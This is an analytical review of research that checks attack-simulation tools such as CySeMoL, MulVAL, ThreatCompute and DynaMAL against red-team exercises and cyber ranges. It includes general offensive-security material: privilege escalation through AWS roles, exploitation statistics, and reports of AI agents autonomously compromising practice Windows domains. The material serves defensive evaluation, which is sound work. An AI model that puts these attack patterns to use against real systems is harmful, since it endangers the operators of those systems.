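At Baltic Cyber Shield, a red team of 16 attacked networks defended by six blue teams of six to ten people. The networks imitated those of a critical infrastructure operator and included some industrial control equipment. Before the exercise, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues asked the players to estimate the probability of running code on a machine in a blue team's network (*Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, 2012).

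Fifteen people completed the questionnaire. They seem to have come from five of the blue teams and not from the red team, so they were predicting attacks that other people carried out. Three rated their own security expertise as very high, and one said they had none.

The eight scenarios differed in whether non-executable memory was on, whether the attacker could use the service as a legitimate user, and whether the available exploit was for a high-severity or medium-severity flaw. The attacker could connect to the service in every scenario. The average estimates were as follows.

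| Attacker has user access | Severity of the flaw | Memory protection on | Memory protection off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Yes | Medium | 74.6% | 65.7% |
| No | High | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| No | Medium | 42.9% | 43.7% |

User access raises the experts' estimates by about 28 percentage points on average. In three of the four rows, the experts gave the attacker a slightly better chance with the memory protection on. That difference could easily be random, but they evidently didn't expect the protection to help much. Holm and colleagues suggest that a skilled attacker can adapt an exploit to get around it. In P2CySeMoL's table for attacks on unknown services, however, the same protection cuts the attacker's success rate by between a third and nine tenths.

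From these answers Holm and colleagues derived a formula with access and severity as its only inputs. For an attacker with access and an exploit for a high-severity flaw, it predicts a success rate of 80.5%. (The averages above imply a stronger effect of severity than the published formula, and a prediction of about 83%.)

### What the red team achieved

The researchers could check only one of the eight scenarios, the one with access, a severe flaw and no memory protection. They looked at seven systems that every blue team had to keep running in the part of its network open to the outside. They excluded one blue team because it misunderstood the scoring and blocked all traffic to that part of its network.

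The intrusion detection program Snort raised about three million alarms on the recorded traffic. Around 19,000 of them came from the red team's own computers and matched the signature of a code execution attack. One exploit can set off many alarms, so Holm and colleagues merged those with the same attacker, target and port that were less than 30 seconds apart, which left 169 attempts. Snort doesn't reliably detect whether an attempt succeeded, so the researchers identified successes from the red team's screenshots and the notes of observers who sat with the attackers.

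| System | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| External firewall | 9 | 7 | 77.8% |
| Customer portal | 16 | 9 | 56.3% |
| Public website | 40 | 17 | 42.5% |
| E-mail | 23 | 8 | 34.8% |
| News | 21 | 5 | 23.8% |
| Historian (stores process data) | 42 | 9 | 21.4% |
| DNS and time server | 18 | 1 | 5.6% |
| All seven | 169 | 56 | 33.1% |

The overall success rate of the observed attacks was 33.1%, compared with a predicted rate of about 80%. The lowest estimate among the 15 experts for this scenario was 50%.

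The counts in the two columns come from different records, so the rates are less certain than they look. Snort would have missed exploits without a known signature, and the researchers ignored attacks launched from machines the red team had already taken over. Both omissions make the true rate lower than 33%, though any unlogged intrusion would raise it.

### What counts as one attack

Part of the gap may come from how the question was worded. Holm and colleagues asked the experts to imagine having to "carry out an arbitrary code execution attack against a service", without stating how many tries this included. An expert might well have pictured adjusting an exploit until it ran, but the researchers counted each run separately. They point out that the red team compromised all seven systems at least once, so the success rate was 100% if an attack means a series of tries.

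A short series of tries can be enough for the prediction to come true. If each try succeeds independently with probability 0.331, the chance of at least one success in four tries is 1 − 0.669⁴, or 80%. Real tries aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and may repeat an exploit that can never work, but the calculation shows how much the comparison depends on whether success is measured per try or over a series of tries.

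The attacker's skill matters at least as much. Holm and Sommestad (2017) later ran 1,223 exploitation attempts for *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, using ready-made exploits chosen from a vulnerability scanner's results. Eight attempts (0.7%) succeeded, all with the same exploit. They concluded that attacks on servers are still too difficult for novices who can't adjust their tools. The success rate of remote code execution can therefore range from under 1% to 100%, depending on who attacks and how often they may try.

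CySeMoL's surveys described the attacker more specifically, as a professional penetration tester with a week to prepare, so the exercise doesn't show that those answers were too high by a similar amount.

The gap may also arise because the scenario didn't quite match the exercise. The 80% estimate assumes that the attacker has a user's access to the service, but Holm and colleagues couldn't establish whether this was true of each attack. They expected the effect to be small, though the experts' own estimates imply a large one. The formula gives 52% without access, which would remove more than half of the gap.

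Holm and colleagues also considered whether the experts had pictured the external firewall, where 78% of attempts succeeded. They thought this unlikely, because the individual estimates ranged from 50% to 99% and the questionnaire described a general target. Some respondents may not have been experts, although many looked better qualified than the person who came closest, who estimated 50% and had 13 years of experience and a self-rating of three out of five.

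### Seven systems that look the same in the model

None of this explains why the red team succeeded 14 times as often per attempt against the firewall as against the DNS server. In the study's model, both had the same memory setting and flaws of the same severity. User access might account for some of the difference, if the attackers had it on only one of them.

Some scatter is normal with so few attempts. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 97% for the firewall and from close to zero to 27% for the DNS server, so the two don't overlap even though both are wide. If all seven systems had the same underlying rate and the attempts were independent, differences as large as those in the table would arise less than once in a thousand exercises, so the model almost certainly leaves out something important.

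A missing variable is a more serious problem for attack simulation than the 80% figure. Researchers can lower an average that is too high, but without the missing variable the tool cannot rank the systems. A model that gave all seven systems a success rate of 33% would be right about the exercise as a whole, but it would not help a blue team with time to protect only one machine choose which one. CySeMoL includes some conditions that the study left out, such as address randomisation and traffic inspection, so it would distinguish more cases, but it still gives the same probability to any two machines whose recorded properties and connections match.

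It is unclear which variables to add. When Holm and colleagues asked the respondents what was missing, five people made five suggestions: monitoring, updates, sandboxing (confining a program so that it can't affect the rest of the machine), unknown vulnerabilities and misconfigured services. Holm and colleagues suggest address randomisation.

Holm and colleagues found no significant interactions among their three variables and suggest that future surveys might skip many combinations. With ten yes-or-no variables, each expert would have to give 1,024 estimates to cover every combination, but only 11 if each variable has a fixed effect regardless of the others. Fifteen respondents are few to support the conclusion that variables don't interact. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their remark that non-executable memory is said to be a strong defense when combined with address randomisation,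 which is an interaction.

### Whether better weights would have helped

Holm and colleagues weighted all 15 respondents equally. They had no test questions from which to calculate Cooke's scores, so they couldn't test whether his method would have come closer to the observed rate. They expected it to help because some respondents' estimates were closer to that rate than others.

Weighting the experts could have helped only to a limited extent, because a weighted average can't fall below the lowest estimate in it. All 15 estimates for the observed scenario were 50% or higher, so even putting all the weight on the best expert would have left a gap of 17 percentage points. Weighting can reduce the influence of poor experts, but it can't remove an error that all the experts share, such as a misunderstanding of the question.

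Later work supports choosing experts by their test results instead of their reputation. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014) analysed four cyber security surveys with 271 respondents in total. An expert's calibration had no significant correlation with experience or self-rated knowledge, the usual grounds for hiring a consultant. It did correlate with how closely the expert agreed with the others, at 0.407 on average. That accounts for about 17% of the variation in calibration, so agreement is only a rough guide for researchers who have no test questions. Experts can also err in the same direction, as they did at Baltic Cyber Shield, where all the respondents' estimates were on the same side of the observed rate.

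The form of the answers may matter even more than the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed predictions by 530 experts in various fields. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights improved the predictions by 46% over combining only their medians with equal weights. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Respondents at Baltic Cyber Shield had to give a single percentage for each scenario, although some told the researchers they would have preferred to give a distribution.

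Asking more people for single-figure estimates may not help. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in such forecasts seem to include a few enormous ones. If so, the average may never converge, however many forecasts are added. An estimated probability can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, so this problem mainly affects the estimates of time needed by tools that calculate a time to compromise, where one expert may say two days and another ten years.

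CySeMoL's weighted estimates for attacks on servers range from 15% to 67%, while the averages at Baltic Cyber Shield range from 43% to 86%. The observed 33% falls only within CySeMoL's range. This doesn't show that the weighting helped, because Sommestad and colleagues asked about different conditions, and their experts might have given lower figures under any weights. To test the effect of weighting, researchers would have to give the same experts both the test questions and the scenarios, then count the attacks under a definition that everyone knew in advance.

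## MulVAL against two red teams on 199 machines

Researchers at Baltic Cyber Shield checked estimates for a single attack on a service the attacker could already reach. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) checked predictions for whole networks, where an attacker may have to take over several machines in a row. As far as they knew, nobody had compared an attack graph tool with observed attacks before.

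The test used MulVAL, which is related to the KTH tools but isn't one of them. MulVAL takes its list of software flaws from a vulnerability scanner. In this test it produced no probabilities, but it reported whether an attacker could run code on each machine, and with what privileges.

Neither Sommestad nor Sandström had developed MulVAL, so their test is more independent than the KTH group's tests of its own tools. But Sommestad had co-developed CySeMoL, which takes a competing approach.

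### Eight organisations, two teams, 48 hours

The test environment had more than a thousand virtual machines, of which the researchers monitored 199 in eight fictitious organisations. Some had only a few computers, while others had several network segments separated by firewalls. The machines ran common office and server software on various versions of Windows and Linux. Much of the software was out of date, on some machines by a decade, to give the attackers a realistic chance of getting in. The networks had no custom-built applications or large business systems.

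Scripts took the place of employees, sending emails, visiting websites and opening files in patterns taken from the computer use of 17 real people at two research organisations and a game developer. Unlike most people, the scripts clicked every link and opened every attachment they received. The researchers applied MulVAL's setting for "incompetent" users, who fall for malicious links and attachments, to every machine with a scripted user.

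One red team came from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Sommestad's employer, and the other from the Swedish Armed Forces. From noon on a Tuesday in November 2012 until noon that Thursday, they searched the networks for hidden secret keys, using only public tools and known exploits. They logged 134 penetration attempts and compromised 40 machines, gaining full administrator rights on each.

The researchers gave MulVAL unusually good information about the networks. They took the layout from the files used to generate the machines and the permitted connections from the firewall settings. They also scanned the machines repeatedly for flaws with Nexpose, a commercial scanner. MulVAL derived 495,360 attack paths from this information.

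### Predictions and outcomes

| MulVAL's prediction | Taken over | Not taken over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover possible | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Takeover impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 |
| All machines | 40 | 159 | 199 |

MulVAL predicted 6 of the 40 compromises (15%) and correctly cleared 85 of the 159 machines that the teams didn't take over (53%). The teams took over 8% of the 80 machines it flagged and 29% of those it cleared. If the eight organisations had protected the 80 flagged machines, they would have covered 6 of the machines that the teams later took over. A random choice of 80 would have covered 16 on average.

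The machines were not independent of each other, because the teams took over 24 of the 40 compromised machines through one Windows flaw, CVE-2008-4250, which Nexpose had missed. Had they been independent, a result this bad would occur by chance less than once in a thousand exercises. If all 24 were among the 34 machines that MulVAL wrongly cleared, then without them the teams took over 10 of 95 cleared machines, or 11%, which is close to the 8% for flagged machines. The exercise is therefore good evidence that MulVAL's predictions were of no use on these networks, but weaker evidence that machines cleared by such predictions tend to be taken over more often than flagged ones.

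We can also be more certain about the 34 misses than about the 74 apparent false alarms, because a takeover disproves the prediction that it was impossible, while a machine that survives for 48 hours may still be vulnerable. The teams logged fewer penetration attempts than there were machines, so they probably never attacked some of them. On the 74 flagged machines, they sometimes found nothing worth trying, and they rarely used a reliable exploit from one of MulVAL's paths. They more often guessed passwords or emailed malware. If some of the 74 had been compromised in a longer exercise, both the 8% and the 53% would have been higher.

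### Missing flaws and a wrong rule

In all 34 misses, the attackers used a flaw that Nexpose hadn't reported. This is unsurprising, since an earlier test found that scanners detect only about half the flaws in a network. MulVAL treats an unreported flaw as absent, so a single omission can remove every path through a machine.

Sommestad and Sandström then added the missing flaws by hand and reran the analysis, which corrected only 7 of the 34 misses. On the other 27 machines, MulVAL now found that an attacker could run code, but only with limited rights. Under its rules, a network exploit gives the attacker a user's rights, and only an exploit run on the machine itself gives full control.

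That rule was wrong for all seven flaws the scanner had missed, each of which gives an attacker full control immediately. The US National Vulnerability Database rated six of them as having full impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so MulVAL's developers could have seen from public data that the rule was too optimistic.

The rule also distorted the correct predictions. After the first correction, MulVAL predicted 13 of the 40 compromises, but its paths always included a second step that the real attackers didn't need. In these paths, the attacker first gained limited rights, then exploited a second flaw or used an administrator's account found elsewhere. An administrator who followed MulVAL's path might fix only the second flaw and see the machine change to "impossible", even though attackers could still compromise it through the first flaw.

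| Version of the analysis | Compromises predicted, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Original scan | 6 |
| Missed flaws added | 13 |
| Missed flaws added and privileges corrected | 40 |

(The last figure comes from the paper's results. Its conclusion says "all but one".)

The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the researchers knew which flaws the attackers had used when they made the corrections. A company would have to find those flaws in advance. A tool can also predict every compromise by flagging every machine. In a looser test, a machine counted as open if an attacker could run code on it with any privileges. MulVAL then predicted all 40 compromises, but it also flagged the vast majority of the machines that the teams never took, so its list would give an administrator little help in deciding where to start.

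The paper doesn't give the number of false alarms after both corrections. It may be similarly high, because once network exploits give full control, many machines that were open only to limited access would count as open to takeover.

### Was the test fair?

Among the objections Sommestad and Sandström anticipate is that the attackers were unrepresentative, since the teams included no malware authors, botnet operators or disgruntled employees. They reply that MulVAL's developers never defined the attacker it assumes, and that teams with known exploits are a good match for a scanner that looks for known flaws. They add that even if a tool assumes a different kind of attacker, its predictions should correlate with what these teams achieved if it is accurate. This argument is convincing for machines that MulVAL wrongly called safe, because a machine that people with public tools can take over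 in two days is not safe from a more capable attacker either.

Another objection is that the attacks weren't independent or random. The teams chose their targets, spent hours on some machines and dismissed others in seconds. A random sample of attacks would have included more hopeless ones, which are easy to predict, so MulVAL might have scored better. But real attackers don't choose at random either, and people looking for known flaws should, if anything, have preferred the machines that MulVAL flagged. The test was realistic in that respect, but the attacks still weren't independent, and 24 takeovers through the same flaw, CVE-2008-4250, are much less informative than 24 through different flaws.

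MulVAL's defenders could also object that the exercise tested Nexpose rather than MulVAL. The researchers partly accept this, but MulVAL still missed 27 of the 40 compromises after they had supplied the missing flaws. They also consider the scanner part of the product, because supporters of attack graphs call them practical on the grounds that scanners can supply the data. MulVAL's developers support a different scanner, Nessus, but the earlier test of scanners gave no reason to expect better results from it. The objection still matters to anyone planning to improve such a tool, because developers can quickly correct a rule about privileges, for example by using the impact ratings in public databases, whereas finding the half of the flaws that the scanner missed is much harder.

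The last major objection is that "possible" may mean only that an attack can't be ruled out, in which case the 74 flagged machines that the red teams did not take over are not errors. The researchers reply that this reading can't explain the 34 takeovers that MulVAL had classed as impossible. They add that a tool designed for the worst case would have treated network exploits as giving full control. This reading also makes MulVAL much less useful, because an administrator with 80 flagged machines and almost half a million unranked paths needs to know which are likely. The researchers suggest probabilistic ranking, based on expert estimates like those in CySeMoL, as one possible improvement.

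Two other objections, about the logs and the networks, are weaker. Screen recordings of half the attackers showed that the logs were accurate apart from some unreported failures. The networks were unusually vulnerable, but their flaws were old and well known, which should have made prediction easier.

### What applies to CySeMoL and MAL

CySeMoL and P2CySeMoL can avoid MulVAL's first problem because they can estimate the probability of a flaw instead of relying on a scan.

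Suppose 60% of a company's older servers have a severe flaw and a scanner detects half of these flaws. Of 100 such servers, the scanner finds the flaw on 30 and misses it on another 30, while 40 don't have it. A server with a clean scan therefore has the flaw with probability 30/70, or 43%. MulVAL would set this probability to zero, while a tool that uses 43% still includes attack paths through the server and shows the user that the server's safety is uncertain.

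Expert estimates can be far off, though, as they were at Baltic Cyber Shield. A tool that samples each flaw independently would also ignore that servers copied from one installation share their flaws. This matters in practice, as the 24 machines that fell to CVE-2008-4250 show.

How a MAL simulation treats unknown flaws depends on the attack language and the instance model, not on MAL alone. A coreLang model filled in from a scanner's report would repeat MulVAL's misses unless the modeller also added generic vulnerabilities for flaws the scanner may have overlooked.

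The second problem, the wrong rule, can affect any of these tools. The software applies the same attack logic, mistakes included, to every machine. MulVAL did this with the 27 machines it still missed. Probabilities don't help if the mistake is in one of CySeMoL's logical entries, because an attack step with zero probability stays at zero however many samples the computer draws.

coreLang could avoid MulVAL's particular mistake, provided that the modeller has correctly recorded the identity under which each application runs.

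Sommestad and Sandström argue that their result should also hold for the attack graph tools TVA and NetSPA, which share MulVAL's main features. This is plausible for the missing flaws, since these tools also depend on scanners, but less clear for the privileges, because each tool has its own rules. The figures of 15% and 53% don't transfer to CySeMoL or coreLang, which use different data and logic. The test also doesn't show whether predicted probabilities or times are right, because MulVAL predicted neither.

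Researchers could, however, reuse the design of the test to evaluate CySeMoL. If someone had modelled the eight organisations in CySeMoL before the exercise, the tool would have estimated the probability of compromise for each of the 199 machines. If those estimates were accurate, the red teams should have compromised about one in five of the machines rated at around 20%. CySeMoL assumes a professional attacker with public tools, which matches these teams fairly well, though its attacker has a week and the teams had two days.

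### Later tests and measured attack times

KTH's *Attack Simulations for Defense* describes an attack simulation as "a virtual thought experiment replicating many parallel penetration tests". The obvious check is to run real penetration tests on the same architecture and compare the results. Nobody seems to have published such a test for CySeMoL, securiCAD or a MAL-based language with a red team on a realistic enterprise network, or a comparison of these tools' predicted times to compromise with the times attackers needed.

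The closest later study, by Katsikeas and colleagues, compared coreLang with experts and training data. However, its data came from practice systems rather than networks like those of the eight organisations, where most machines survived.

*Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) compared 18 formulas based on severity ratings with the times of 34 successful attacks, but didn't test an architecture-based tool. The data came from an international exercise with more than 100 participants. This seems to be the journal version of the study that Holm had cited when discussing CySeMoL. Formulas that used only the most severe flaw on a system did worse than those that considered all its flaws. An attacker with several ways in may need less time than the worst single flaw suggests, which supports using tools that consider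 every route. But the sample contains only successful attacks, so it can't show whether a formula distinguishes machines that get compromised from those that don't.

In *A Quantitative Framework for the Validation of Twin-Based Cyber Defense*, Baiardi and Sammartino (2025) simulate intrusions on a model of a network and validate them without a comparison with attackers. At each step, they check that the attacker has the privileges the step requires and gains exactly those its definition specifies. This catches inconsistent simulations, but MulVAL's rule about network exploits would pass. If the definition says that an exploit gives limited rights, a simulation in which the attacker gains limited rights is consistent.

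AI agents have made attack times easier to measure. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports how long AI models took to compromise three connected Windows domains on a practice network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 needed 134 minutes and the older Opus 4.6 needed 182. Both worked inside a program that planned and checked their attacks. Models without it took three to five times as long when they got comparably far, and often ran out of time. Researchers can reset such a network and repeat the attack many times, which would give them a distribution of attack times to compare with a simulated time to compromise. They would need a separate attacker profile for each combination of model and program.

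Live networks are also becoming available for this kind of research. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent system called ARTEMIS came second overall. The study did not test attack predictions, but if researchers modelled such a network before an attack, they could test the model's predictions without using deliberately outdated machines.

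A repeat of the 2012 exercise under the same rules would now involve stronger attackers. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* finds that publicly available AI models have made complex attack tasks accessible to people without expertise, including some that neither novices nor fairly advanced users could do with the chatbots of 2025. CySeMoL's assumption of "publicly available tools" now implies a more capable attacker than the surveyed experts had in mind around 2010. For that reason alone, CySeMoL's success rates may now be too low.

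## Building models automatically: AWS, Kubernetes and a cyber range

Sommestad and Sandström had files describing the whole network for the MulVAL test, but few companies do, so an engineer usually has to build the model by hand and keep it up to date. In HackerNoon's *A Flexible Simulation Framework for Modeling Cyber Attacks*, Lagerström, one of MAL's creators, says that building attack graphs by hand is time-consuming and error-prone, and that the results aren't very trustworthy. MAL generates the graph, but someone still has to build the instance model.

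Cloud computing makes this easier. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) set up rented servers, storage and networks through a programming interface, which also returns a description of what is in the account and who may do what with it. A program can read that description and rebuild the model as often as the customer likes.

### Reading a model out of an AWS account

KTH's attack language for AWS began as a student's *Master Thesis Project* (2018), which took its attacks from a literature review. The language later became the basis of a commercial product, securiCAD Vanguard. KTH's *Proactive risk and threat simulations in the cloud* describes a joint project with foreseeti and the payments company Klarna. The partners wanted to copy an organisation's cloud environment into a model and attack the copy, without affecting the real environment's availability or cost.

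*Cyber Security Assessment with Attack Simulations* (Johnson, 2019) describes how the software collects the account's configuration and the results of a vulnerability scan, and turns them into an instance model. The software then generates the attack graph and uses Monte Carlo simulation to find the attacker's shortest paths to valuable assets.

Many of these paths depend on permissions. An AWS policy consists of statements that allow or forbid actions on resources. In the attack language, an attacker who assumes an identity also satisfies the policies and statements attached to it. For example, if a web server's role allows it to read a storage bucket of customer records, an attacker who takes over the server can read the bucket without exploiting a second flaw. A vulnerability scan alone would miss this step because the bucket has no vulnerability to detect.

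Engström, Johnson and colleagues published the language in 2023. According to KTH's summary, they tested it mainly on four third-party AWS environments. They also measured its performance on models from anonymous users and compared it with a similar open-source tool. As of March 2020, the language could represent the essential AWS structures and threats, and it covered problems similar to those behind real incidents. It lacked some attacker tactics, and the data collection missed details such as planted credentials.

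The missing credentials are the more serious gap, because they result from how the software builds the model. The interface shows that a server exists and what role it has, but not that a script on it contains a password. A model built only from configuration data would have lacked both sets of stored credentials in the Ukrainian power grid attack.

Rereading the account updates only the instance model, not the attack language. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) points out that research on attack graphs also treats the rules as something to compute once from a snapshot. A company could rebuild its model every hour and still simulate only the attacks described in a two-year-old attack language.

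### ThreatCompute: a language model writes the rules

Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many machines. Each program is packaged in a container, one or more containers form a pod, and the pods run in a cluster. Tools can read the configuration through an interface that Kubernetes provides.

*Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) describes KubeHound, which derives possible attacks from stored configuration files, and KuTIE, whose graph has arrows only between services that have exchanged requests. An intruder can also use a permitted connection that has been idle for months, so the configuration is the safer basis for predicting attacks.

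*ThreatCompute* (Wimbauer, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) automates the rules as well as the instance model. Like MAL, it separates general attack rules from the particular system, but a language model generates the rules, which an expert would write in MAL.

ThreatCompute first reads the cluster's components from the Kubernetes interface. Two scanners, Trivy and Kubescape, add known flaws, misconfigurations, exposed secrets and excessive permissions. The language model, Mistral NeMo, then works through four tasks:

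1. It summarises what each component is and what it may be for.
2. It sorts the containers into categories, such as storage or networking.
3. For each category, it selects the goals an attacker could pursue there from a list in MITRE ATT&CK.
4. For each goal, it names suitable techniques from Microsoft's threat matrix for Kubernetes, with a target and any goal the attacker must have achieved earlier.

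The fixed lists are meant to stop the language model from inventing attacks. They also exclude any technique that isn't in Microsoft's matrix.

To produce the attack graph, the software sends simulated attackers on random walks through the cluster. The attackers are more likely to choose components that take less time to compromise. A component that takes two days gets half the weight of one that takes one day. A walk succeeds if it reaches a damaging technique, such as data destruction, within 15 steps. The successful walks together form the graph.

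In one of the test applications, 122 of 200 walks (61%) succeeded. Every technique attempted in these walks works, so a walk fails only when it reaches its step limit or has no next step to take. The 61% is therefore not the probability that an attacker compromises the cluster.

### A time to compromise with a floor of one day

ThreatCompute calculates a time to compromise for each component with a revised version of the 2005 Idaho formula:

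T = P₁t₁ + (1 − P₁)(1 − u)t₂ + (1 − P₁)u t₃

The three times belong to the same situations as before: the attacker has an exploit ready, has to develop one, or has to wait for a new flaw. P₁ is the probability of having an exploit ready, and u is the probability that no known flaw is usable otherwise. The main change is that severe flaws now count for more:

P₁ = 1 − e^(−(m/k) × Σ bᵢ/10)

Here bᵢ is the severity of flaw i on a scale from 0 to 10, m is the number of exploits the attacker has, and k is the number of flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database (270,139 at the time). An expert has 5,800 exploits and a novice has 2,418, based on the public Metasploit collection.

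Wimbauer and colleagues also updated the time needed to develop an exploit to one day for an expert, 10.8 days for an intermediate attacker, 20.6 for a beginner and 30.4 for a novice. They used a report on how soon flaws were exploited after publication, 12% of them within a day and more than half within a month, and spaced the four skill levels evenly between a day and a month. But the report measured the time until anyone in the world used a flaw, which is different from how long one novice would need.

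The time needed when an exploit is ready, t₁, is one day multiplied by 10/x, where x is the rating of the component's most easily exploited flaw. Under CVSS version 3.1, x is at most 9.46, so t₁ is at least 1.06 days. For an intermediate attacker and a container with a thousand flaws of average severity 6, P₁ is above 99.99%, and the whole formula then gives t₁.

The most frequently attacked pod in each of the two test applications had a time of exactly 1.06 days. This looks like the formula's minimum rather than a finding about those pods. The value depends on McQueen and colleagues' somewhat arbitrary one-day constant from 2005.

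The shortest path to destroying data in the first application took 4.2 days, which matches four steps at 1.06 days each, all targeting the same pod. The calculation in effect adds about a day for each technique, including deleting the data, although someone who already controls the pod could do that with one command. The times may still help to rank components, but they aren't a reliable estimate of how long a security team would have to respond.

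### What the scores leave out

The two applications, Kubernetes Goat and Kubernetes Goof, are deliberately insecure and used for training. The language model generated 449 techniques for Goat. ThreatCompute found 29 (97%) of the 30 different techniques named in Goat's attack tutorials, though the paper reports 93%.

Wimbauer and colleagues don't report how many of the 449 techniques were wrong. They count 48 techniques in Microsoft's matrix, and a program that listed all 48 for every component would have found 30 out of 30. Goat's tutorials are also public, so they may have been in the language model's training data. The model could even have identified the application, because the container images in its input had "k8s-goat" in their names.

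Two language models also rated how well ThreatCompute's descriptions of the techniques matched the tutorials. For comparison, they rated variants of four reference descriptions.

| Description compared with the reference | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The same text | 9.5 |
| The same text, slightly reworded | 7.13 |
| ThreatCompute's description | 6.62 |
| A description of a different technique | 3.0 |

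Most of the descriptions were evidently about the right techniques. But Mistral NeMo, which wrote them, was also one of the two judges, and no human experts rated them. A description can also match the tutorial's technique even if the attack isn't possible on the component the language model assigned it to.

Some steps in the published paths are doubtful. In Goof, the shortest path to hijacking the cluster's computing resources begins with stolen cloud credentials, such as AWS keys. The researchers ran Goof on a local cluster, so this step probably came from the general list rather than from the system. Later on the path, the attacker executes commands through a privileged container before exploiting the flaw that allows code execution. ThreatCompute checks that the attacker achieved a required goal earlier in the walk, a much looser condition than an AND step in MAL.

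About half of Goof's successful walks (80 of 158) stayed within one component. For those walks, the attack graph adds little to a list of that component's flaws. Techniques for collecting and stealing data were also rare, because the system model has no objects representing sensitive data. The tool would therefore be less informative for a company that mainly fears theft than for one that fears an outage.

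Mistakes in generated rules are also harder to correct than mistakes in rules written by hand. MulVAL's wrong rule about privileges affected every machine, but its developers could fix it once for all users. A language model may make different mistakes for each cluster. It may also produce different rules when run again on the same cluster, since the researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. If a company adds a defense and regenerates everything, part of the change in the results could come from the new rules. Keeping the generated rules fixed and having an expert review them would solve both problems, but the language model would then only be drafting an attack language for a human to finish.

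### Defenders trained on a model and tested on real machines

Nyberg and colleagues built a model from 37 virtual machines in a cyber range, an isolated network for practising attack and defense. Osquery, a program that reports on the machine it runs on, supplied the accounts, operating systems and network addresses. The researchers added the network layout from a separate file.

They had no practical way to derive vulnerabilities from Osquery's data, so they gave every machine one vulnerability. They also gave each machine one set of credentials and one set of data. In this model, a well-maintained server is as vulnerable as a neglected one, and the machines differ mainly in their connections and importance. The attack language was a reduced version of coreLang with nine asset types, 49 attack steps and two defenses.

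The researchers used the model to train automated defenders in the MAL Simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. The defenders then protected the real virtual machines against Lore, an automated attack tool, for two hours at a time. A defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. It was penalized for compromised machines for as long as they stayed compromised, and also for machines it had disabled.

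In its "guided" setting, Lore took the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "exploratory" setting, it chose machines more randomly. The table gives the average costs (lower is better) when simulated office workers were also using the network.

| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule: act on every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
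| Trained without false or missed alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Trained with 1% false and missed alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Five people with experience in log analysis | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Every automated defender did more harm than the guided attacker would have done alone. Against the exploratory attacker, the defender trained with noisy alerts led to 21% less harm than doing nothing, while the human operators led to 74% less. Only two people faced that attacker, but the gap is large.

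The two trained defenders learned from the same attack graph, one with noise and one without. The one trained with noise beat the fixed rule against both attackers, with and without office workers, while the other lost to the rule every time. The model's attack logic was therefore good enough to train a useful defender, but only when the simulation also included errors in what the defender sees. On the range, each attack step had a 3.3% chance of a false alert at each time step while the office workers were active. A defender watching 100 attack steps would therefore see about three false alerts every 30 seconds.

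Other differences between the simulator and the range also had little to do with attack logic. Shutdown commands sometimes failed in the range, although they always work in the simulator. By mistake, the machine where Lore started had no monitoring software, so the defenders could never expel the attacker. Lore malfunctioned for several rounds, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it until comparing those defenders with one that did nothing.

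The experiment doesn't test the simulator's times or probabilities, because a defender can do well just by learning where an intruder is likely to go next. Nyberg and colleagues also report no simulator scores to compare with those from the range, so readers can't tell how much performance the defenders lost when they moved from the simulator to the range.

They did run Lore without a defender to estimate how often it compromised each machine, and they published their logs, attack language and training scenarios. Other researchers could use these to compare predicted and observed compromises machine by machine, as Sommestad and Sandström did for MulVAL. Since every machine in the model has the same vulnerability, the comparison would mainly test how well network position predicts an attack.

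### Attackers who change the system

In an early version of the experiment, the simulated office workers switched machines back on after the defender shut them down. The researchers disabled this behaviour, but real systems change during an attack, and in a cloud the attacker can change them quickly.

For example, an intruder in an AWS account may be allowed to create functions, small programs that the cloud runs on demand, and assign them roles. The intruder can then create a function with a more powerful role and use it to read a storage bucket. The original attack graph contains no steps for this new function. *Modeling and Simulating Cyberattacks with Dynamic Graphs* (Engström, 2026) traces the KTH group's interest in this problem to its work on AWS.

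A modeller could add a hypothetical function in advance, but only for changes that someone has foreseen. The software also cannot prepare a graph for every possible architecture, because an attacker who can create or delete 30 objects independently can produce 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Many clouds let users create far more than 30 objects.

*A Metalanguage for Dynamic Attack Graphs and Lazy Generation* (Engström, Nebbione and Ekstedt, 2024) proposes a different approach, now called the Dynamic Meta Attack Language (DynaMAL), in which an attack step can add objects to the instance model or remove them. In the paper's example, the asset type "CreateFunction" has an attack step, "execute", that adds a function to the resources in a namespace. The software generates only the part of the graph that the simulation needs, and it derives new attack steps from the updated model after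 the attacker changes the system.

The researchers tested DynaMAL on three scenarios from CloudGoat, a collection of deliberately vulnerable AWS environments. Each scenario requires the attacker to create or destroy resources. The software searched for solutions with ant colony optimisation, in which many simulated ants take random routes and mark the shorter ones more strongly, so that later ants tend to follow them. A second search method then refined the routes. Engström reports that the two methods together found near-optimal solutions to all three scenarios.

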